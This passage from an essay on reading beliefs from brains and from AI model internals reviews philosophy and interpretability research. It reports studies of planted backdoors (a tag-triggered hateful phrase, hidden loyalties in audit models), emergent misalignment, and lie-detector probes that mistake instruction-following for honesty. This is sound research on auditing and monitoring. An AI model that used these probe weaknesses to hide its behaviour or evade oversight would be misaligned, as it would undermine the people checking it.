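David Lewis's puzzle about Karl comes from *Radical Interpretation* (1974), which suggests several principles for limiting the possible answers. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter attributes to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given what has happened to him. Under the principle of rationalisation, she chooses beliefs and desires that make sense of what he does. Lewis also required that the meanings of Karl's sentences fit together systematically and that his speech normally reveal his beliefs.

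Like simultaneous equations, these principles might together give an answer that no single one gives. Lewis wanted to know what makes an interpretation correct, not to offer a practical method, so he gave the interpreter every physical fact. Those facts include how Karl behaves and what the world does to him, so even this ideal interpreter does not work from a brain alone.

The principles conflict in cases of delusion. Edwin had excellent evidence that the woman in his kitchen was Clara, so charity supports the interpretation that he believed it. Rationalisation supports the interpretation that he believed she was an impostor, because otherwise it is hard to see why he changed the locks. A similar conflict arose in the decoder example, where the language model ranked "impatient" above "impostor". An interpreter has to allow that a deluded person is unreasonable about one subject, but if she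 allows too much unreasonableness, almost any belief will fit what he does. Lewis hoped that his principles would leave only one good solution, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Philosophers who equate belief with being disposed to act, speak and feel in certain ways think it is a mistake to look for a belief as a separate item. Eric Schwitzgebel, who defended a modern version of this dispositional account in 2002, thinks a person believes something to the extent that their dispositions match the pattern typical of that belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to go there when they want one, say yes if asked, and be surprised to find the shelf empty.

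1. A belief is a pattern of dispositions.
2. Many different mechanisms could produce the same pattern.
3. So a person can have a belief without any particular part of the brain being that belief.

This argument may show that nobody will find Edwin's belief in one place, but not that nobody can discover it from his brain. Chemists can predict that a sugar cube will dissolve without finding a part of it that is its solubility. A scientist who understood Edwin's brain well enough could likewise work out what he would do if Clara knocked at the door, what he would say about her and how he would feel. She would learn his belief from predictions like these across many situations, which would take far more knowledge than reading an inscription.

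A dispositional account also suggests a way to settle the case of Sam. Suppose someone had offered him a secret bet, for his life savings, that an honest jury would admire his son's paintings. If he knew they were bad, he would presumably refuse. Nobody ever offered him the bet, so his biography does not contain the answer, but his brain might determine what he would have done. If so, Dennett was too quick to suppose that nothing could decide between the two hypotheses, and we could learn something from Sam's brain that we could not learn from a complete record of his life.

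However, Sam might have refused the bet and still felt sincere pride whenever he looked at the paintings. He would then fit part of the pattern for each belief. The same is true of the patient who said the nurses were poisoning him but ate their food. On Schwitzgebel's account, such people are in between believing and not believing, and once we have described all their dispositions, there is nothing left to discover. We therefore could not use a brain scan to determine whether they really believe.

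### When does brain imaging count as mind reading?

These arguments set very different standards for reading a mind. Rathkopf and colleagues set a low one on purpose. They say that neuroscientists read a mind when they meet four conditions:

1. They find out something about mental content.
2. They do so from a prediction about the experiment, such as which picture the person was looking at.
3. During the test, the person does not deliberately produce words or other conventional symbols that the prediction relies on.
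4. The program that makes the prediction receives only recordings of the brain as its input.

The third condition excludes some impressive technology. If a paralysed patient agrees with her doctor to count backwards for "yes" and imagine a calm lake for "no", a scanner can pick up her answers, but she is communicating in a code. The condition also excludes implants that decode attempted speech, because their users are talking rather than having their minds read. One man produced almost two million words with his implant.

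By contrast, a simple experiment from 2001 qualifies. Volunteers looked at pictures while researchers scanned them, and a program learned to tell from the scans what kind of object each person was seeing, such as a face or a house. Rathkopf and colleagues conclude that mind reading has been going on for about twenty years, though they agree that this example is underwhelming. They therefore propose four ways in which one experiment can be better than another:

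- It distinguishes between more alternatives.
- It works on people or material unlike those used in training.
- It detects thoughts that do not depend on what the researchers are showing the person.
- It relies less on background knowledge.

The third is especially relevant to beliefs but is hard to check. If someone lets her mind wander, researchers have no stimulus to compare with the result. One team partly solved this by having people wear cameras for three weeks. Weeks later, the volunteers lay in a scanner and looked at photographs from their own and other people's cameras. The program could tell almost perfectly which photographs showed a volunteer's own experiences. Its answers depended on each person's past, but the researchers could check them against the camera record.

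Rathkopf and colleagues also argue that no decoder will capture every possible thought. A decoder may distinguish thoughts of a chair from thoughts of a table, but the person may be thinking of it as a Barcelona chair, or as one that Mies van der Rohe designed in 1929. However many alternatives a decoder can handle, someone can have a more complicated thought. This is true, but it is a weak limit, since people also fail to put some of their own thoughts into words.

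The definition fits experiments on perception better than it fits beliefs. Knowing that a man is looking at a face tells us something about the content of his mind, but not whether he believes the face is his wife's. An autopsy also can't meet the second condition, because there is no experiment to make a prediction about. But if a future pathologist correctly worked out from Edwin's preserved brain that he thought Clara was an impostor, it would be odd to deny that she had read his belief because he had never been in a scanner.

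### Which arguments would stop Edwin's pathologist?

None of these arguments shows that a brain is unreadable. Some rule out one kind of reading, and others describe what else a reader must know.

| Argument | Does it forbid reading? | Consequence for the pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| Leibniz's mill | No | She needs a reliable correspondence, not an explanation of perception |
| Wittgenstein's seeds | Only if his supposition is true, and the evidence is against it | She can reasonably look for a correspondence |
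| Dennett on brain writing | No | She must show how an inscription affected Edwin's behaviour and fitted his other beliefs |
| Externalism | It forbids reading the full content from the brain alone | She must find out whom Edwin lived with and how people around him used words |
| Davidson on laws | It forbids an exceptionless dictionary | She must accept some risk of error |
| Dispositional accounts | No, but some questions may have no yes-or-no answer | She must work out what Edwin would have done and felt |

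Fodor's theory and Lewis's principles are not in the table because both explain how physical facts could determine beliefs. Fodor's theory gives the pathologist some reason to hope for separate, structured items in the brain. If he is wrong, she would have to understand how Edwin's brain worked as a whole before she could read even one belief from it.

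## Do inspection methods work on systems we already understand?

Even if a brain is readable in principle, researchers need methods that can read it. Such methods are hard to test on brains because when a study concludes that some region handles faces or self-restraint, nobody knows the right answer to check it against. Engineers know how their own machines work, so a machine makes a fairer test.

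### Three video games on one chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in almost identical form, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon and mapped the connections between the processor's 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. A simulation based on this map was accurate enough to run real games.

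Jonas and Kording treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours of the chip that ran them, as if it were an animal. They could record every transistor at every moment and damage any one of them precisely, which no neuroscientist can do with the neurons in a human brain.

They also knew what a good explanation would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers, then fetches the next one. The part that adds is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Most computer science students learn this, so the methods ought to get an observer at least part of the way to this explanation.

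### The "Donkey Kong transistors"

In their lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still started and drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |

Damaging any one of the last 186 transistors stops one game and spares the other two, but no transistor on the chip is specialised for a game. Each contributes to some simple operation that any program might use. Someone who didn't know how the chip works might wrongly conclude from the damage that each of the 186 was devoted to a particular game, such as Donkey Kong.

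Suppose a transistor matters only when an addition carries a digit into the next column, and only Donkey Kong, of the three games, does such an addition while starting up. Damaging the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong, but a fourth game might need it too. Studies of brain lesions can mislead in the same way. If damage to a region makes people aggressive, the region may do something much more general that happens to matter for restraint.

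### What the other analyses found

An algorithm that sorts cells into types by their connections found several types of transistor on the chip, although physically there is only one. Some of its groups reflected real differences in what the transistors did, such as storing information.

Neuroscientists also look for cells that respond to a particular feature of the world. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose switching rate depended strongly on the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. The five they examined had no direct role in setting brightness, and the researchers suspected that the pattern came from differences between stages of the game.

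Average activity in different parts of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. Granger causality analysis tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip holds the results of its sums. For the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

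The most successful analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording could recognise the matches because they had a list of 25 known signals. An observer without the list would have had to interpret the patterns unaided, and even an observer with the list would not have learned that the chip fetches and decodes instructions.

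### Is a processor too unlike a brain?

Jonas and Kording accept that the differences between this chip and a brain call for caution. A small team designed the chip in a few years, whereas brains evolved. Brains also do far more things at once, and a neuron has thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor. These differences matter most for the lesion experiment, because 44% of the transistors stopped every game when jammed, whereas brains have more redundancy and healthy regions can sometimes take over from damaged ones.

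In other respects the chip should be easier to understand than a brain, because it has one kind of transistor and no randomness, and the researchers had complete data. Jonas and Kording see little reason to think that their methods would be more informative about brains. Their experiment shows that results can look just like successful neuroscience and still mislead, though it can't prove that the methods fail on brains.

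One could also object that Jonas and Kording chose poor methods, and they largely agree. They think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single sum. Someone who already suspected that processors contain adders could have searched for one. The wiring map was a success, since the simulation depended on it.

An inspector could still learn something from the chip without understanding how it works. The chip's overall activity had a different rhythm in each game, so a decoder trained on labelled recordings could probably have identified which game was running. But the decoder would be of little use for a game that wasn't in its training data.

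### How many explanations fit one small network?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithms inside neural networks. They can record and alter everything, as Jonas and Kording could, but training produces the network's weights, so usually nobody knows in advance which algorithm the network uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the field's own standards would at least lead to a single answer.

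Researchers trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that A or B is 1, but not both. Another is to check separately for A without B and B without A, and accept either.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
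| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first method uses the "A or B" and "A and B" columns, and the second uses the two "without" columns. The two methods produce identical outputs, so one can tell which a network uses only by looking inside it.

The network had only two layers of three units each between its inputs and its output, so Méloux and colleagues could search it exhaustively. They listed every circuit, meaning a part of the network that still connects input to output when everything else is removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates without contradicting the units' activity, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

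They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of units that might carry out their steps. To test a match, they copied a group's activity from a run on one input into a run on another, then checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more circuit interpretations, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, but never to a single interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

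These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. The network also computes XOR under every explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But uniqueness matters when the question is about motives. Sam's behaviour could not settle whether he admired his son's paintings. Inspecting his brain might not settle it either, just as inspecting the XOR network ruled out neither algorithm.

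The networks were tiny, so the problem might be milder in large models, but there are signs of it there too. Many researchers study language models with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a long list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept the model uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same part of an 8-billion-parameter language model, changing only the autoencoders' random starting values. Only about 30% of the features were the same. They conclude that such a list is a useful way to divide up the model's activity, but not a full inventory of what the model uses.

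### Findings from networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some false positives were almost certain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI researchers have a similar problem, and that correcting for the number of tests solves only part of it.

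A network with random weights is the AI equivalent of a dead salmon. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with randomised weights. A second language model described each feature, and the researchers scored each description by how well it identified the text that activated the feature. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained model.

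The descriptions may still have been accurate. A random network passes on information about which word it has received, so a feature may respond to "Tuesday" even though the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. A good score therefore shows that a description fits, but not that the model learned the concept. Heap and colleagues did find that features in the random copies mostly responded to one word or word fragment, whereas those in the later layers of the trained model were more varied. The gap in scores was also wider in small models.

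In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, to see how many each would find. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, so the method can work under favourable conditions.

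Tests that intervene on a network can also mislead. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if researchers may use an arbitrarily complicated translation between the two. They then got a perfect score on such a test with randomly initialised language models, for a task that those models cannot do, so the score came from the translation. Researchers can avoid this result by allowing only simple translations, but then they have to assume that networks encode information simply.

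### Looking for a mechanism that someone planted

Researchers can also plant a mechanism in a model and see whether a method finds it. In the clearest cases, they convert a written program directly into a network's weights. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a system that learns to recover complete programs from such weights. It also describes another method that has extracted readable programs from small networks trained in the ordinary way. Both methods successfully read algorithms from a network's structure, though in systems much simpler than a large language model.

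*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) reports a success in a more realistic setting. The researchers trained language models to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a prompt began with a certain tag. In one test, they let the examples of this behaviour change only 504 of the 4,032 units they had added to the model, so they knew where its mechanism had to be. In the median model, 98% of the circuit their search found was among those 504 units, compared with 12.5% expected by chance and 11% in control models without the restriction. Removing the circuit eliminated the behaviour on all 4,000 new prompts and left the model's ability to follow instructions almost intact.

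The searchers already knew the tag and the phrase, however, and had used a form of training designed to make mechanisms easy to find. The test covered only three models, and in one of them just 57% of the circuit was inside the set. Even here, other sets of units could produce the same behaviour as the circuit.

A rule is harder to discover when the inspector does not already know it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict 90 more.

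| What the investigator had | Model gave no explanation | Model explained truthfully | Model explained falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the best internal tool | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Also the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |

The best tool estimated how much each fact influenced the decision. It was much better at identifying the relevant facts than at recovering the exact rule. Sparse autoencoders and several other tools added almost nothing, apparently because they detected which facts were in the prompt rather than which ones affected the decision. A truthful explanation from the model was more useful than any internal tool, but a false explanation was worse than having none. An inspector who can't tell whether a model is honest therefore has some reason to use internal tools, though the gain from using them was under five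 percentage points.

Questioning also worked well on the 56 models in Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026). These models have hidden behaviours, such as political loyalties, that direct questions do not reveal. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied this dependence by planting the same quirks in models in different ways. One quirk was a set of eight false beliefs about baking cakes. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, yet the success of the interpretability tools still varied widely. The tools often did worse when the researchers had blended the quirk into a stage of the model's normal training, and generally much worse when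 the model had learned it by imitating another. Earlier successes may therefore have depended on planting methods that left unusually clear traces, and a belief picked up in ordinary training could be harder to find.

### Three controls

These results suggest three controls for anyone who claims to have found a mechanism or a belief. The first is a random baseline, which means applying the same method to a system that cannot contain what the researcher is looking for. Twenty randomised copies of a trained network can be enough. If the trained network scores higher than all of them, the probability of that happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Van den Heuvel's team used the same idea when they ran lesion network mapping on random lesions.

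The second control is to intervene. If a circuit produces a behaviour, removing or altering it should change that behaviour as expected and leave others alone. This guards against mistakes like the screen-brightness one, where a transistor's activity was related to something it did not control. But the Donkey Kong transistors would pass this test, and so would the random language models that Sutter and colleagues matched to an algorithm.

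The third is a prediction about new cases, preferably ones unlike those used to develop the explanation. Anyone who believed that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong would predict that a fourth game could run without them, and could easily check. The prediction should also be better than one based on behaviour alone, as Zhong and colleagues required.

Few methods meet such standards yet. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judged four common families of methods by whether their claims can be proved wrong, reproduced and used for prediction. None clearly met all three criteria. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still found no widely accepted standards for comparing methods.

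Brains allow fewer of these checks. Pathologists can use comparison groups and blind tests, and epilepsy surgery is a kind of intervention. But Edwin's pathologist can't intervene, because his brain no longer produces any behaviour to change.

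## Can a language model's beliefs and character be read from its internals?

An engineer studying a language model has advantages that a pathologist lacks. She can record every weight and activation, run the same conversation a thousand times, and change a single number in one copy while leaving another copy alone. If she suspects that an internal feature affects what the model writes, she can remove it and see whether the output changes. But the numbers are unlabeled, so she still has to work out what they mean.

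### A log of what a model believes and wants

Chalmers wants researchers to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as their beliefs and goals. He calls this propositional interpretability. Its central challenge is thought logging, or building a system that records all of a model's most relevant attitudes as they change. A log might show that the model came to believe the user was a doctor and then formed the goal of ending the conversation.

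Chalmers expects this to take a long time and describes several obstacles. Researchers have worked mostly on belief and knowledge, and have barely studied desires, intentions or suppositions. "Belief" and "desire" may also be too crude to describe a machine, in which case we will need better categories. Finally, some representations are not structured like sentences. For example, a mouse's inner map of its surroundings can be accurate or inaccurate, but a log written in sentences would capture it only roughly.

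Chalmers also avoids arguing about whether language models have minds by suggesting "generalized" attitudes for AI. In this sense, a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70, whether or not it has a mind. A model's "beliefs" can be understood in the same way here.

A complete thought log would reach the fourth level, the particular belief or motive, but nobody has built one. Researchers do have probes that estimate whether the model treats a sentence they supply as true.

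### How to train a truth probe

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. The main model studied in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers.

1. The researchers collect simple statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
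2. They run each statement through the model and record the numbers at one layer when it reaches the final full stop.
3. They fit a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers, so that the weighted total tends to be high for true statements and low for false ones.

The probe then gives a probability that a new statement is true:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, μ is the average list for the training statements, and w is the list of weights, which researchers call the truth direction. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. If there were only two activations, with weights 2 and −1, and a statement's activations were 1 and 0.5 above average, the total would be 1.5 and the probability about 82%.

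The labels "true" and "false" come from geographical facts and don't depend on anything the model has said or done. This independence is useful, but it also means the training never involves the model's own opinion.

Researchers evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, perfect sorting gives 1, and getting every pair the wrong way round gives 0.

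Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities, and from the fourth layer onwards these probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. The researchers then tested the probes on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." Between layers 4 and 10, the AUROC fell to about 0, meaning that the probes systematically rated true negated sentences as false and false ones as true.

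A probe would behave this way if it had learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together and ignored "not". On plain statements, this gives the same answers as detecting truth. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers, where probes trained on plain statements also worked well on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that probes of early layers may pick up surface features of a sentence before the model has computed whether the sentence is true.

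Even in later layers, the probes were reliable mainly for facts the model could recall. They did much worse when the model had to count cities in a list or do several steps of arithmetic. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the truth direction. Anyone who claims to have found a model's truth direction therefore has to specify the layer, the kind of statement and the instructions the model was given.

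### What does a model believe while playing a part?

If someone asks a language model to play Edwin, it will insist that Clara is an impostor. A minute later, speaking as itself, the same model will say that doubles do not replace people's wives. A truth probe might show whether anything inside the model changed along with its words.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried this with historical figures. For Charles Darwin, they wrote false statements he would probably have accepted, such as that an invisible aether carries light waves, and false statements on similar topics that he would have rejected. They had a 70-billion-parameter model play 15 characters, using methods that ranged from a simple instruction to further training.

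For comparison, they also gave models narrow harmful training that causes emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes malicious on many unrelated subjects. They scaled the probe so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also challenged the models on the false claims and asked questions whose answers depended on those claims.

| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
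|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training in a character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful training | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A model that had merely learned to answer like Darwin sounded convincing but hardly changed inside, and it usually gave up the claim when challenged. Sturgeon and colleagues reasonably describe this as shallow role-play. The other two rows are harder to interpret. Deeper character training and harmful training both produced models that defended false claims more than half the time, but the shift measured by the probe was less than half as large for the character training. (For harmful training, the shift was measured on claims such as denials of historical atrocities, while the percentages cover a wider range of statements.) The character-trained model did not really believe much of what it said if we trust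 the probe, but it did if we judge belief by behaviour.

After imitation training, the aether statements and similar ones averaged 0.43 on the probe's scale, although that training had moved them by only 0.05. So these old errors seem to have scored well above ordinary falsehoods from the start, possibly because many old books assert them. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how likely a statement is to appear, or how well it fits with other statements, instead of belief.

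### Testing the lie detectors

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested these rival explanations directly. They define a model's default belief as what it consistently says in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, when it has no incentive to lie. They then had three models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and collected 8,916 responses. A good lie detector should flag the flat-earther's answers, because they contradict what the model says as itself.

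Most of the eight earlier probes seemed to do this well. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, and every true answer followed an instruction to be helpful, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character instruction. They also built three sets of questions in which the true answer lacked something that usually accompanies truth:

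- Likelihood. The model sees a series of wrong answers that earn points, which makes another wrong answer more likely than a right one.
- The character's belief. The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13.
- Compliance. The model must put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]".

The table gives the AUROC for four of the earlier probes and a new one, all in the 70-billion-parameter model.

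| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Same instruction | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given information | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
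| The new probe's training set | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The most damaging results are in the last column, where these four probes nearly always scored an incorrect answer in the requested brackets above a correct answer in other brackets. This suggests that the probes had largely learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. In ordinary training data, honest answers also follow instructions, so nobody would have noticed that the probes were detecting the wrong thing.

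von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe partly on cases where the model had been told to answer wrongly, so its perfect score for compliance is no surprise. Its results with the flat-earther and the other characters are better evidence, because it had not seen them in training. But there are probably more false cues to find. In one of the other models, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests, yet scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character instruction.

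The tests also leave out false beliefs, the case that matters most for delusions. The researchers discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so the model's default belief always matched the truth. A probe that detected facts would have scored as well as one that detected the model's beliefs. To tell the two apart, someone would have to collect the model's sincere mistakes and check whether the probe rates them as true.

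At best, then, a truth probe reaches the fourth level in a restricted form. It can help to decide whether the model treats a given sentence as true or false, but someone has to think of the sentence first. A probe for Edwin would help only an inspector who already suspected that his trouble was about Clara.

### Inferring belief from behaviour

Economists infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept, and the same approach works on a language model without examining its internals. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether one number could explain a model's answers to many different questions about the same uncertain fact. They used three kinds of case: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.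 There were 500 cases of each kind, and they asked 16 questions about each case. The questions called for a probability, a decision or a bet.

Suppose a bet wins r points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise. It is worth taking if the probability of illness is above 1 / (r + 1). A model that puts the probability at 25% should therefore refuse a bet that wins two points, where the threshold is 33%, but accept one that wins four, where it is 20%. If its answers follow this pattern across all the questions, it is behaving as if it had a single degree of belief, z. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some answers and used it to predict the others:

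logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. Each question has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

For the most capable models, the predictions ordered answers correctly between 80% and 95% of the time. The probability a model gave when asked had more than 90% of the predictive power of all its other answers combined. Weaker models were much less consistent. They often required a higher probability before acting when the researchers described the same choice as a bet.

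The method also gave evidence about what holds the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models begin reasoning about a case several times, and asked for a probability after each opening. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which opening the model had produced. Each model's weights were the same every time, so someone inspecting only the weights could not have known which opinion a particular conversation would produce.

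This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for predicting what strong models do, at least for single decisions about yes-or-no facts. It does not show what inside the model corresponds to z. It also sets a standard for probes, which should reveal something that we could not learn by asking the model for a probability. They could do so when a model has a reason to lie.

### Knowing the wall is there

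A model may also contain information it does not use. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a model to collect a key and unlock a door in a small maze described in text. Before the model began reasoning about a move, a probe could detect with 100% accuracy whether the model had the key, and could usually locate the model's position to within one square. In three illustrative failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

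The researchers decoded the model's position from its activations and inferred its preferences from its choices. They then measured how far each move fell short of the best one, given that decoded position and those preferences. This gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.27 when the model reasoned before moving. But its position was harder to decode after reasoning, so the better moves did not come from a clearer internal representation of its position.

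The size of the gap is uncertain because some of it may come from errors in inferring the model's preferences. Before the model reasoned, the inferred preferences predicted only 29% of its moves in new situations, when guessing among four directions would get 25%.

The experiments that intervened on the model are more convincing. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the model's written reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, its choice usually followed the new text. Editing the activations they could decode information from had much less effect. Language models may not need some of the information that probes find in them, just as Dennett's locust did not seem to need its accurate signals about its wings.

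Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a more general difference between reading a model and controlling it. They compared the direction that best detected truthfulness or positive sentiment with the one that best changed the model's output when added to the activations. The two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. This makes sense because a good detector ignores activations that vary a lot for other reasons, even if they affect the model's output.

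They also tested whether a probe made for one model could read another. They fitted a conversion between the two models' activations using text unrelated to the concept. The converted probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance accuracy that probes made for the second model achieved. Fitting the conversion requires running both models on the same text, so Edwin's pathologist could not do the same with his brain.

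### Do the words mean anything?

All this assumes that there is something for a model to be right or wrong about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny it. Their argument has two premises:

1. What a speaker's words mean on a particular occasion depends on what the speaker intends.
2. Language models do not have the necessary intentions.

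If someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", only her intention determines whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that all words depend on intentions in this way, because sounds and marks could mean anything until people settle on a way to use them. In their view, language models lack such intentions because they train on text alone, without information about the things the words refer to.

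One reply is that models borrow their meanings from human speakers, much as Putnam could talk about elms though he couldn't recognise one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing works for someone who repeats an ambiguous remark she overheard, but that most uses of ambiguous words are not like this.

The first premise is plausible for people. The second needs more support, because it depends on a model's internals. If a model's activations distinguished the animal bat from the cricket bat, and changing those activations made its next sentence about cricket, they would do part of what an intention does. They might still not refer to real bats. This would matter to anyone who wanted to say what a model believes about the world, but much less to an engineer who wanted to predict what it would write or do.

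A test based on Moore's paradox shows how language models can handle talk about belief without using it as people do. Saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd even though both halves could be true, because people who assert something present themselves as believing it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 models mostly recognised the absurdity. With reasoning switched on, the models were 53 percentage points more likely to accept such a sentence when the speaker was only reading its first half from a worksheet. But their judgements about what a speaker would say did not match their judgements about what a listener should infer, and they often recalled a rule about the paradox in their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. If so, we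 should be careful about treating a model's "I believe" as a report of its internal state.

### Measuring a trait with a persona vector

Character may be easier to read than belief, because there are fewer traits than propositions. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, give the procedure:

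1. The researchers describe a trait and instruct the model to show it while answering a set of questions. They then instruct it to answer similar questions without showing the trait.
2. They record the model's activations at one layer and average them over each response.
3. They subtract the average for responses without the trait from the average for responses with it.

v = average(h with the trait) − average(h without the trait)

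Suppose again that there are only two activations. If they average 3 and 1 in malicious answers, and 1 and 2 in harmless ones, the vector is (2, −1). To monitor the trait, a researcher multiplies each activation of a new answer by the corresponding number in the vector and adds the results. The average harmless answer scores 0 and the average malicious one scores 5, so an answer with activations of 2.5 and 1, which scores 4, is much closer to the malicious average. To steer the model, she adds a multiple of the vector to its activations as it writes. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) uses both techniques, tracking how strongly different traits appear during a single answer and then changing the balance between them.

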